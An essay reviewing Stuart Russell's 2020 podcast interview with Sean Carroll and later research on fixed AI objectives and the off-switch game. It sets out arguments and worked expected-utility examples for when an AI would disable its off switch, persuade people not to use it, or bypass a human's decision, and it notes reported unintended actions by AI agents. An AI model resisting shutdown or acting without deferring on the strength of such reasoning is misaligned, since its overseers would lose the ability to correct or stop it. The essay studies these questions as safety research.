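# Stuart Russell on Sean Carroll's Mindscape: the 2020 interview on human-compatible AI

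## The interview, and its picture of intelligence and of AI in 2020

The physicist Sean Carroll released *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview of about 85 minutes, on 27 April 2020 as episode 94 of his podcast, Mindscape. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the best-known AI textbook with Peter Norvig. His book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* had come out some months earlier, and the interview loosely follows its argument. For the first 35 minutes, Carroll asks what AI is and what it cannot yet do. The two then discuss the dangers of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that makes better real-world decisions than people do. Shortly before the one-hour mark, Russell proposes his remedy of building machines that are uncertain about what people want.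 Carroll presses him on what human preferences are, and they end by looking 50 years ahead.

### Intelligence as achieving objectives

Russell gives the working definition of artificial intelligence that the field has used since its beginnings, in which people give a system an objective and the system finds a way to achieve it. The objective may be a goal to reach or a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, in which case the system tries to get the highest score. Russell gave CNN (2023) much the same definition, with the example of a navigation app asked for the way to the airport. He calls this way of building machines the "standard model" of AI. People specify the objective in advance, and the machine takes it as certain. He had already used the term in February 2020, in an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. He considers the standard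 model an engineering mistake because people often specify the wrong objective, but his account of intelligence starts from it.

The definition is very broad. Carroll asks whether a pocket calculator is also optimized to add numbers correctly, and Russell agrees that no sharp line separates AI from ordinary programs. A thermostat lies at one end of a continuum, with humans far along it and room beyond them. Systems further along pursue more complicated objectives in more complicated worlds, and the most complicated worlds known are those with people in them. Russell also repeats an old complaint of AI researchers, that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Route-finding on a phone relies on algorithms from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and hardly anyone now thinks of it as AI.

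Carroll then suggests that the board game Go, at which the program AlphaGo had beaten the human champions, is the same kind of task as route-finding, while driving a car is a different kind. Russell agrees. A Go player knows exactly what each move does to the board and what counts as winning. A driver knows neither, because other road users make their own decisions and a passenger who says "take me to the airport" has stated only a small part of what she wants. If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, she does not want a 200-mile detour that gets her there an hour after her flight has left. Even on an ordinary day, people don't agree on how much risk a driver should take to save five minutes.

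Russell called driving an unsolved problem in 2020, and he had already given the Carnegie Council figures for the reliability it requires. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel. A good one has no serious accident in that time, so is "eight nines" reliable, or 99.999999% per second. A car with six nines would kill its passenger about once a month. Russell thought that the public would want nine nines, and that leading developers such as Waymo were getting closer only by day, in good weather and on well-marked roads. In January 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) about whole streets in San Francisco full of driverless cars. Driverless taxis are now a working service there, so "unsolved" no longer fits. Passengers' requests are still incomplete, though, and the developers have had to fill in the rest.

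### Rational choice

Carroll wonders whether all intelligence amounts to maximizing something. Russell replies that economists are the people most convinced of this, and that they had a general theory of it by the 1940s. It starts from a person's preferences among possible futures. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

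EU(a) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here a is the action, the o's are its possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the utility function. (Russell, speaking off the cuff, has the decision-maker divide by the probabilities. The correct operation is to multiply.)

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are these:

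- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The person's preferences do not run in a circle. This is transitivity, the axiom that Russell explains.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it could not be outweighed.
- If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

The utilities come from a person's choices. Suppose a diner likes sausage pizza best, then plain, then pineapple, and that sausage has a utility of 1 and pineapple a utility of 0. She chooses between a plain pizza for certain and a gamble between sausage and pineapple, and the odds change until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens at a 60% chance of sausage, plain pizza has a utility of 0.6. She will therefore choose plain pizza over a coin toss between sausage and pineapple, which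 has an expected utility of 0.5.

Russell defends transitivity by describing what would happen to a diner whose preferences violated it. Suppose she prefers sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple, and will pay one dollar for each improvement (Russell names no price). She starts with a plain pizza and $10. She pays a dollar to swap it for sausage, another to swap that for pineapple, and a third to get back to plain. She now has the pizza she started with and $7. Her preferences give her no reason to stop, and after ten trades she has no money left. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. It is a good argument against circular preferences, but the other axioms need their own defence, and Russell is much less sure that real people satisfy them.

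Russell stresses the words "as if" because the theorem concerns a person's choices and leaves open how the brain makes them. When a finger comes at someone's eye, they blink without calculating the expected utility of a scratched eyeball, but the calculation would have led them to do the same thing.

Carroll then asks whether AI programs, at least, really do the calculation. "Yes and no", says Russell, because in many situations exact optimization is computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could finish it. A planner that has ten options at each step and looks 50 steps ahead, for example, has 10⁵⁰ possible plans to compare. A machine that checked a billion billion plans a second would need 10³² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Looking 100 steps ahead squares the number of plans. Russell concludes that neither people nor machines can be perfectly rational,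 and that what matters is how much closer machines can get than people.

### What AI lacked

Russell said people cope with this difficulty by planning in layers. Someone writing a book is, at any moment, typing one letter of a word in a sentence of a chapter. AlphaGo could look perhaps 50 moves ahead, but if each move were a command to a muscle, 50 of them would cover about a tenth of a second. A PhD takes five or six years and, by his estimate, a trillion such commands. Planning programs had handled layers since the 1970s, and one application scheduled a factory's production for a month, down to some 600 million operations. In each case, though, a person had to supply the layers. Russell called the ability to invent them one of the big missing pieces of AI.

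That gap has narrowed a great deal. AI agents now carry out long pieces of work without anyone spelling out the intermediate steps. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, and that models reached it in April, though three hours is still far shorter than a PhD. Russell's own account of how people plan may help explain the progress. He says people inherit units of action such as "getting a PhD" or "emailing someone" from their culture, rather than each inventing them. Large language models, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, learn from a vast amount of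 that culture's writing and may have picked up many of these units that way. If so, they have less need to invent the units than Russell supposed, but it remains unclear how well they do where no one has written the units down.

The second gap was common sense. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a machine needs background knowledge to understand language, and they had tried with little success to write that knowledge down in mathematical logic. They struggled to describe even how to make an omelette, because "not runny but not overcooked" is hard to state in logic. By 2020 most of the field had turned to deep learning, which tunes very large circuits on data, with no knowledge entered by hand. Russell said that a circuit trained on millions of animal photographs will recognize animals but cannot tell you which of them could pick up a suitcase. He did not think any machine learning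 system of the day could really answer such questions, although developers could make a system appear to by training it on millions of similar questions with their answers.

Today's chatbots easily answer the suitcase question without special preparation. Russell had been more accurate in February 2020, when he told the Carnegie Council that AI would figure out language in the coming decade.

### The University of Tokyo exam

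To show how little a high score can mean, Russell told Carroll, incorrectly, that the Japanese researcher Noriko Arai had trained a machine learning system to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Arai's team gave up the attempt in November 2016 because the program could not handle questions that required a broad grasp of meaning. In her 2017 TED talk, reprinted by HOPE English, Arai said that her robot ranked among the top 20% of candidates in the national test and could have entered more than 60% of Japan's universities, but not the University of Tokyo. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), a paper on AI and school exams, also mentioned the end of the project before Carroll's interview. Arai later corrected the host of ACM ByteCast (2023), who made the same mistake as Russell.

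Russell was right that the system did not understand what it read. Arai says so herself, and according to Kuwahara (2018), in *The Limits of AI*, she set up the project to find out what AI could not do. But Russell's remark that the system did no reasoning at all is wrong about the mathematics. Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, describes a program that translated the Japanese text of a problem into formulas and solved them by computer algebra. It scored 80 out of 120 on a mock University of Tokyo exam, more than two and a half standard deviations above the average candidate. The program combined language processing with the logic and symbols of older AI, a version of what Russell went on to recommend to Carroll.

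Russell's description of Arai's system now fits another one. In 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave that year's exam to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, and had teachers from a large cram school mark the written answers. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, the model scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences, where the best human candidate scored 453, and 452 in the humanities, where the best human scored 434. It got full marks in mathematics but only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. An older model had failed in 2024. Kyodo reports that the model tested in 2025 passed, but a company official quoted in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) said it fell short.

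### Breakthroughs and dates

Russell told Carroll that about half a dozen major breakthroughs stood between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI. One was getting AI systems to build their own hierarchies. He did not give a full list, but he told the Carnegie Council that others included combining knowledge with learning and building new concepts on old ones. He allowed that something unforeseen might still be missing even after all these breakthroughs. He expected deep learning to reach a limit, and cited the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers would then have to bring back logic and symbolic reasoning.

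No such wall has stopped progress so far. Todd credits the advance to larger-scale training, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Russell gives a somewhat different account in Handelsblatt, describing the newer "reasoning models" as language models combined with classical algorithms that search through many possible steps of thought. That would confirm part of his prediction. He thinks these models are closer to human-level AI than language models alone, but probably still not enough to reach it.

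In 2020, Russell said that most AI researchers expected human-level, seriously risky AI around the middle of the century, and that he expected it "more towards the end". His view had changed little by June 2022, when he told the World Economic Forum (2022) that the median expert estimate was about 2045 and that he was a little more conservative. In January 2026, he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25% chance that the missing breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble around AI burst, and a 75% chance that the bubble would burst first. He gave no dates, but few people would expect an investment bubble to last for decades, so his forecast suggests at least a 25% chance that the breakthroughs will arrive well before the end of the century.

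Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts suggests that the 2020 estimate was much too late. Russell thought AI researchers expected progress too soon, but their forecasts also turned out to be too late. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders' forecasts were the closest, and only slightly too optimistic. These comparisons do not settle when AI will match people at everything, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output.

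Russell expected the bubble to burst because revenue and profits at AI's present level of ability would not justify the investment. The same review reports that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue has grown faster than the forecasters expected, but the investment is so large that revenue may still not justify it.

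## Why Russell thinks fixed objectives are dangerous, and what Carroll asked

Russell's worry about AI does not depend on a date. He told Carroll on Mindscape that the systems of 2020 posed no risk to humanity's existence, and he expected human-level AI later than most of his colleagues did. What troubled him was that people were investing billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions, with "no plan for what to do when we succeed". His argument that the standard model makes success dangerous runs as follows:

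- Machines may come to make better decisions in the real world than people do.
- People cannot state everything they want, so the objectives they write down are incomplete.
- A machine built on the standard model pursues the objective it has, and a more capable machine will go further in sacrificing whatever the objective omits.
- Such a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
- Intelligence alone does not make a machine act for people's benefit.

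The idea is older than Russell's book. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated the problem in 1960.

### Chimpanzees and asteroids

Russell thinks an AI could be dangerous without being better than people at everything. He told Carroll that chimpanzees can remember a 20-digit telephone number and humans can't, yet humans are destroying chimpanzees. (He is more careful in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his book, where he writes only that their short-term memory is "probably" better.) The comparison is a good answer to the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. By the same reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too,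 but humans would still be a danger to chimpanzees.

The comparison with chimpanzees is much weaker as a prediction of how AI would treat people. Humans evolved in competition with other animals for land and food. Chimpanzees had no say in what humans want, but people will build the machines and choose their objectives, so Russell still has to explain why they would choose badly.

Russell argues that if astronomers found an asteroid likely to hit the Earth in 60 or 70 years, people would start work on a defence at once, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to build. He uses this example against the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The example gives a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because it is distant. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and roughly how much damage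 it would do, and nobody can make either calculation for AI. Russell told Carroll that it is harder to work out how things might go wrong with AI.

Seven weeks after the Mindscape episode, Russell debated the psychologist Steven Pinker on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast (2020) and said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either fix the problem or severely restrict the technology. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer who points out a flaw in a reactor design so that others will change it.

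### Midas and the carbon dioxide request

Russell's oldest example of a badly stated objective is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He got exactly that, so his food, drink and family turned to gold, and he died in misery. The standard model has the same weakness because it works only if people specify objectives perfectly, which they don't do.

His modern example is a request to return atmospheric carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. This would be a good request to make of another person, who already shares most of the speaker's other wishes. But for a machine with no other objective, the simplest solution may be to get rid of the people who produce the carbon dioxide. If the speaker adds that the machine must not kill anyone, it could run a social media campaign for decades to persuade people that having children is immoral, and humanity would die out.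 Russell says the machine will find a way around a third request too.

Russell told Pinker that he expects this pattern because, under fairly general mathematical conditions, an optimizer will push the things its objective omits to extreme values to gain a little more of what the objective counts. Suppose a machine divides 100 square kilometres among forest, farms and houses, and its objective counts only the carbon that the forest absorbs. If each square kilometre of forest absorbs the same amount, the machine will choose 100 of forest and leave no farms or houses. If its owners then require at least 40 square kilometres of farms, it will choose 60 of forest, 40 of farms and still no houses, because any land used for houses would reduce the carbon absorbed.

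Real companies have made mistakes of this kind. Russell described to Pinker an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked for the company. LeCun had written that one would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system an incorrect objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing posts by how likely users are to click on them. LeCun replied that Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the incorrect objective. By Russell's account, then, capable engineers had made the mistake LeCun thought only extremely stupid people would make, though they later corrected it.

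### Why not just switch it off?

Russell says the law requires every robot above a certain size to have a big red off switch. That is enough for a robot in a laboratory, but he doubts it would be enough for a superintelligent machine. Such a machine would have foreseen any attempt to switch it off, so relying on the switch would be like planning to beat AlphaGo by playing a better move. The machine wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

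Suppose a robot's objective gives a utility of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The robot will succeed if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is 1. If the chance of a shutdown is p and disabling the switch reduces utility by c, the robot does better to disable the switch whenever p is greater than c. A rule against touching the switch would be another repair like the one in the carbon dioxide example, since the robot could obey the rule and still talk people out of using the switch.

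Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes a common objection, that AI did not evolve and so has no survival instinct. That is true, but the robot in the calculation disables the switch without one. Pinker makes a better objection in his debate with Russell. He calls it a fallacy that every intelligent system must protect itself, and gives two counterexamples. His iPhone does not stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because its behaviour serves the colony. But the iPhone does not plan, and the bee fits Russell's account rather well. On that account, survival matters only as a means to an objective, and the bee's death serves the colony better than its survival would. Pinker's examples do show that the conclusion holds only for some machines. The machine must be able to foresee and prevent the shutdown, and must need to stay on to achieve its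 objective.

### What Carroll wanted to know

Carroll asked whether someone would write such an AI in C++ or it would emerge from the internet, and whether it would run in a robot or in the cloud. Russell replied that picturing it as a single robot, as science fiction does, was a huge mistake. He expected a composite system running on a good part of the world's cloud computing. He added that harm might also come from many systems interacting, as in the "flash crash", when trading algorithms took a trillion dollars off the stock market in about 20 minutes. He said a machine could act on the world without a body, since Hitler changed the world mainly with words and social media algorithms affect it without arms or legs.

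This explains how a machine might influence people, but not how it would gain enough power to resist them. Hitler needed millions of people to do as he said. Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would depend on people for its processors, infrastructure and robots. Russell does not say so explicitly to Carroll, but the most likely way for an AI to get that cooperation is by being useful to people, as social media already is.

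Carroll then brought up the danger of "artificial stupidity", meaning algorithms that do their jobs badly. Russell said he was worried about the reverse, an algorithm that does its job extremely well when people have specified the job wrongly. He asked Carroll to imagine the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm whose parts include replaceable human beings. It maximizes something like the present value of its future profits, and in the process it is destroying the world, and "we are unable to stop it". (In the debate with Pinker he credits this way of looking at it to Danny Hillis.)

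Carroll was not satisfied. He accepted that the industry was effective, but had called it stupid because it has no self-awareness. He thought people imagine a superintelligence as something more like a human, which knows what it is doing and wants to do it. He asked where such a thing would exist and how it would control the physical world. Russell answered that people tend to anthropomorphize, and moved on to Pinker and Mitchell. This is a good answer on self-awareness, since the industry has done its damage without any, but Russell never properly answered the question about control.

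The fossil fuel industry is also a doubtful example of people losing control to an optimizer. Pinker offered Russell the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and no one has had to pay for the damage. Under that explanation, the objective still omits an important cost, as Russell says. But the industry's customers wanted what it sold, and it is hard to say how far the industry outwitted them and how far they went along with it.

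Carroll accepted the last step of Russell's argument, that AI has no natural tendency to benefit people, telling him he was "completely on your side". His last question on the subject was how vividly anyone could describe the harm: whether AI would misdirect the food supply, make a million subtle interventions on social media, or do something nobody could describe. Russell replied that for any scenario he described, someone would propose a rule against it, and then a different scenario would happen. He had already said that chimpanzees a few thousand years ago could not have worked out how humans would bring about their end.

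A person can expect to lose to AlphaGo without knowing which moves it will play, so Russell has a good reason to say that ruling out one scenario does not remove the danger. But that expectation rests on AlphaGo's record. No machine has a record of defeating humanity, and Russell gives Carroll no other way to judge how likely the danger is.

### What Pinker and Mitchell had written

Russell told Carroll that Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both believe that a sufficiently intelligent entity will, by its nature, act for the benefit of humans. He saw no justification for this, and asked why it would not benefit Antarctic krill or bacteria instead. In print, Russell relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better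 driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Pinker had been saying much the same for years. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and he repeated it in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. When he debated Russell, he expected them to agree that intelligence does not by definition imply any particular goals. Russell therefore misdescribed Pinker's view to Carroll. Pinker finds the separation of intelligence from goals reassuring, because it means that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone.

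Pinker's main objection to the Midas stories is that they describe an incompetent machine. He writes that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. In his view, a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam is not superintelligent, and engineers who gave it control of the planet without testing it would be idiots. Even an ordinary car has brakes and a muffler because its designers had goals besides speed.

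Russell replied that many goals still add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and that an objective with a thousand terms would probably need another million that nobody had thought of. He was also less confident in testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in how it did division (Russell mistakenly said multiplication). Testing a superintelligent machine would be harder, because its developers would have to check what it does to the world as well as what happens inside it.

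Russell gives his best answer to the point about understanding in print, in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thinks that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand them very well, but argues that it would still have no reason to change its plan if its objective did not take those problems into account.

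Even so, Pinker's point has gained some force since 2020. Chatbots now usually infer the unstated parts of a request, and one asked about carbon dioxide does not normally suggest killing everyone. A machine that follows instructions as literally as Midas's wish was granted now seems less likely. It is harder to know whether training makes a system reliably act on what it infers.

Mitchell's view is closer to Russell's description. *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019) replies to Russell's book, and in particular to its carbon dioxide example. She argues that a generally intelligent machine will develop its objectives along with its other qualities, through being embedded in human society and culture, rather than simply having them inserted. She expects common sense, values and social judgment to restrain how it pursues those objectives, because she thinks "general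 intelligence cannot exist" without them. This does amount to saying that a truly intelligent machine would have some humanlike values. But her claim, which she admits she can't prove, is about what general intelligence consists of, and she does not extend it to every powerful optimizer.

Mitchell also suspects that a thinking machine would share many human limitations. She quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Language models partly fit her view, since they got much of their common sense from human writing. But they work at a computer's speed and don't need sleep, which suggests that a machine can have a good deal of ability without the human limitations. As with Brooks, a machine could know a lot about human values without acting on them.

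### Carroll's view since 2023

Carroll (2023) set out his own objections in a solo episode on language models three and a half years after the interview. He said that he was no expert and was willing to change his mind. He sees no reason in principle why a computer could not do everything a human mind does, but he objects that AI researchers use words such as "intelligence" and "values" carelessly.

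He says human values come from being a living organism that has to keep itself in balance. Hunger, pain and even boredom are signals that something needs fixing. In the well-known example, an AI is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. He says its makers have not given it a value, because "values are not instructions you can't help but follow". He therefore thinks "value alignment" is a misleading name for the work of stopping AI from harming people, and prefers "AI safety".

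Russell could accept all this without changing his argument, because an instruction that a machine can't help but follow is what he means by a fixed objective. He and Dafoe had written in 2016 that the danger comes from deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, and that it requires no malevolent consciousness.

Carroll's claim that language models have no goals is a more serious challenge. If he opens ChatGPT and types nothing, it does not get annoyed, whereas his students would if he stood silently in front of them. Russell's argument depends on goals, not annoyance. A program that answers a question and then stops has no unfinished task, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. That was true of most chatbots in 2023. Since then, developers have turned language models into agents that work through long tasks, and these agents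 can evidently persist without feeling anything like boredom or hunger. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes taken actions that nobody intended. It is still unclear, though, whether today's agents have a single, stable objective of the kind Russell describes.

Carroll also argued that people should concentrate on the harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and mistaken decisions about parole, jobs and health insurance. If they learn to regulate those, he said, they "will handle the existential risks". Facebook's change of objective and Russell's own expectation of early warnings both support his argument. The weakness of the plan is that some faults may appear only in more capable systems. For example, watching a machine that cannot disable its off switch does not show whether a more capable one would.

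By June 2026 language models had improved more than Carroll expected, but he was no more worried about extinction. When a listener to Mindscape (2026) asked whether AI agents had changed his mind, he replied that he still hadn't "heard what the risk is". He called the idea that AI will outwit people a shallow analysis because it does not explain what it would mean for an AI to have goals or make plans. He thought people were already foolishly giving AI control over things it should not control. He could imagine planes crashing and people losing their bank accounts as a result, but not the end of humanity, and he would worry about nuclear and biological threats first.

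That second scenario is close to Russell's fear, since he advised in 2020 against handing control to something more powerful. But Carroll calls a risk existential only if it could eliminate human beings, while Russell also worries about a future in which people survive but no longer have power over their machines. In Carroll's examples, people hand a task to AI and then realize that it does the job badly. They can take the task back only if the machine lets them, and Russell's argument about the off switch gives a reason to doubt that a more capable machine would.

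## Machines that are unsure what people want, and the off switch

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He told Carroll that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy people's preferences about how the future goes, and that the machine should treat those preferences as unknown. It would learn about them from what people say and do.

In the carbon dioxide example, suppose the machine knows that people want less carbon dioxide but not whether they want to stay alive. Killing everyone risks doing something they would hate, so the machine has a reason to describe the plan first. They will say no, and it will have given up only a plan that nobody wanted. Russell applies the same reasoning to the off switch. Someone who reaches for it gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something people don't want, which its objective is to avoid. Asking permission and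 accepting shutdown therefore "don't have to be programmed in". A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to look for a way around any rule about the switch. Russell's design is supposed to remove that reason.

### The off-switch game

Russell calls the general model an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and share one payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows at the start what that utility depends on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a very small assistance game.

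A robot is considering one action, which would give a human a utility of U. She knows what U is, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or getting round her in any other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or presses the switch. These are the payoffs:

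| Robot's move | If she would press the switch | If she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a human who never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −30, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

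Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. If the human always makes the choice that is better for her, the robot never does worse by deferring than by taking the better of its other two options. If it also gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, it does strictly better by deferring. The amount it gains is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

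The first quantity is the expected benefit lost if the robot always switches itself off, and the second is the expected harm if it always acts. In the example they are 8 and 6, so the gain from deferring is 6 (8 for deferring minus 2 for acting).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result about the value of information. A person never expects to do worse by getting free information before a decision, because they can always ignore it. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. This works only because her choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

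The robot also has to be uncertain about U. If it is sure what U is, a human who never makes mistakes can tell it nothing new, so it gains nothing by deferring to her, and if she might make a mistake, it does better to bypass her.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

No real person is as reliable as the human assumed in Theorem 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because its task is clear and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

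In the worked example, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The expected utility of deferring is then

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−30) = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below about 43%. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so the robot should defer even to a person who does only a little better than chance. But if the probability of the bad outcome is only 0.01, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e. The robot should then defer only if e is below about 3%, which few people could promise when judging a complicated plan.

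A constant error rate is rather harsh, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a human who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more random choices. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks the action worth +10 about 27% of the time, but wrongly allows the one worth −30 only about 5% of the time. In the original example, deferring to her is worth about 5.6, still well above 2. For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives the gain from deferring as

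Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her choices follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

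Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this treats a mistaken human as someone trying to minimize her own utility. That is an odd way to describe a person, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with two options a mistake means picking the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the robot in this model never learns what she likes. In their own version it does, for example by estimating how much butter she wants in a risotto from the recipes she prefers. They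 still find that the robot must be uncertain about her utility if it is to leave the switch alone.

In the original game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources might disable the switch and consult them before deciding. In the first example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time has an expected value of 6.6. If the robot could disable the switch and then consult records that are wrong only 5% of the time, the expected value would be 7.3. Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it is realistic to assume that a machine would have other sources.

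### What the human doesn't know

A robot may also have a reason to bypass a human who makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows.

In one of their examples, an AI has some code for deleting files from a human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code was written for the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, because it crashes the old system.

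If the AI always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The human therefore does better on average when the AI sometimes doesn't give her the choice.

The problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a superintelligent machine would probably know much that it could not explain in the time available.

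### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

In each of these cases the machine bypasses the human because it expects this to leave her better off. If its probabilities are right, she has some reason to be glad. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines what happens if the probabilities are wrong.

Neth adapts an example from Russell's book, in which an AI assistant called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if it is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Rob could get a wrong answer because Alice mumbles, lies or deceives herself.

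This is compatible with the theorem about the value of information, because deferring differs from learning. Rob never expects to do worse by listening to Alice and then deciding for himself. But if her answers are wrong 2% of the time, he will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

Neth also doubts that machines will always choose to learn. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general. This is a fair objection to calling such a machine "provably" safe, but a weaker one to the idea itself, because a machine that only roughly followed Bayes' rule might still almost always defer. Neth replies that one failure could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible.

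The most serious problem is Rob's prior, the probabilities he starts with, because whether he defers depends on it. Russell wants machines to be uncertain because people can't write down the right objective, but Neth points out that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

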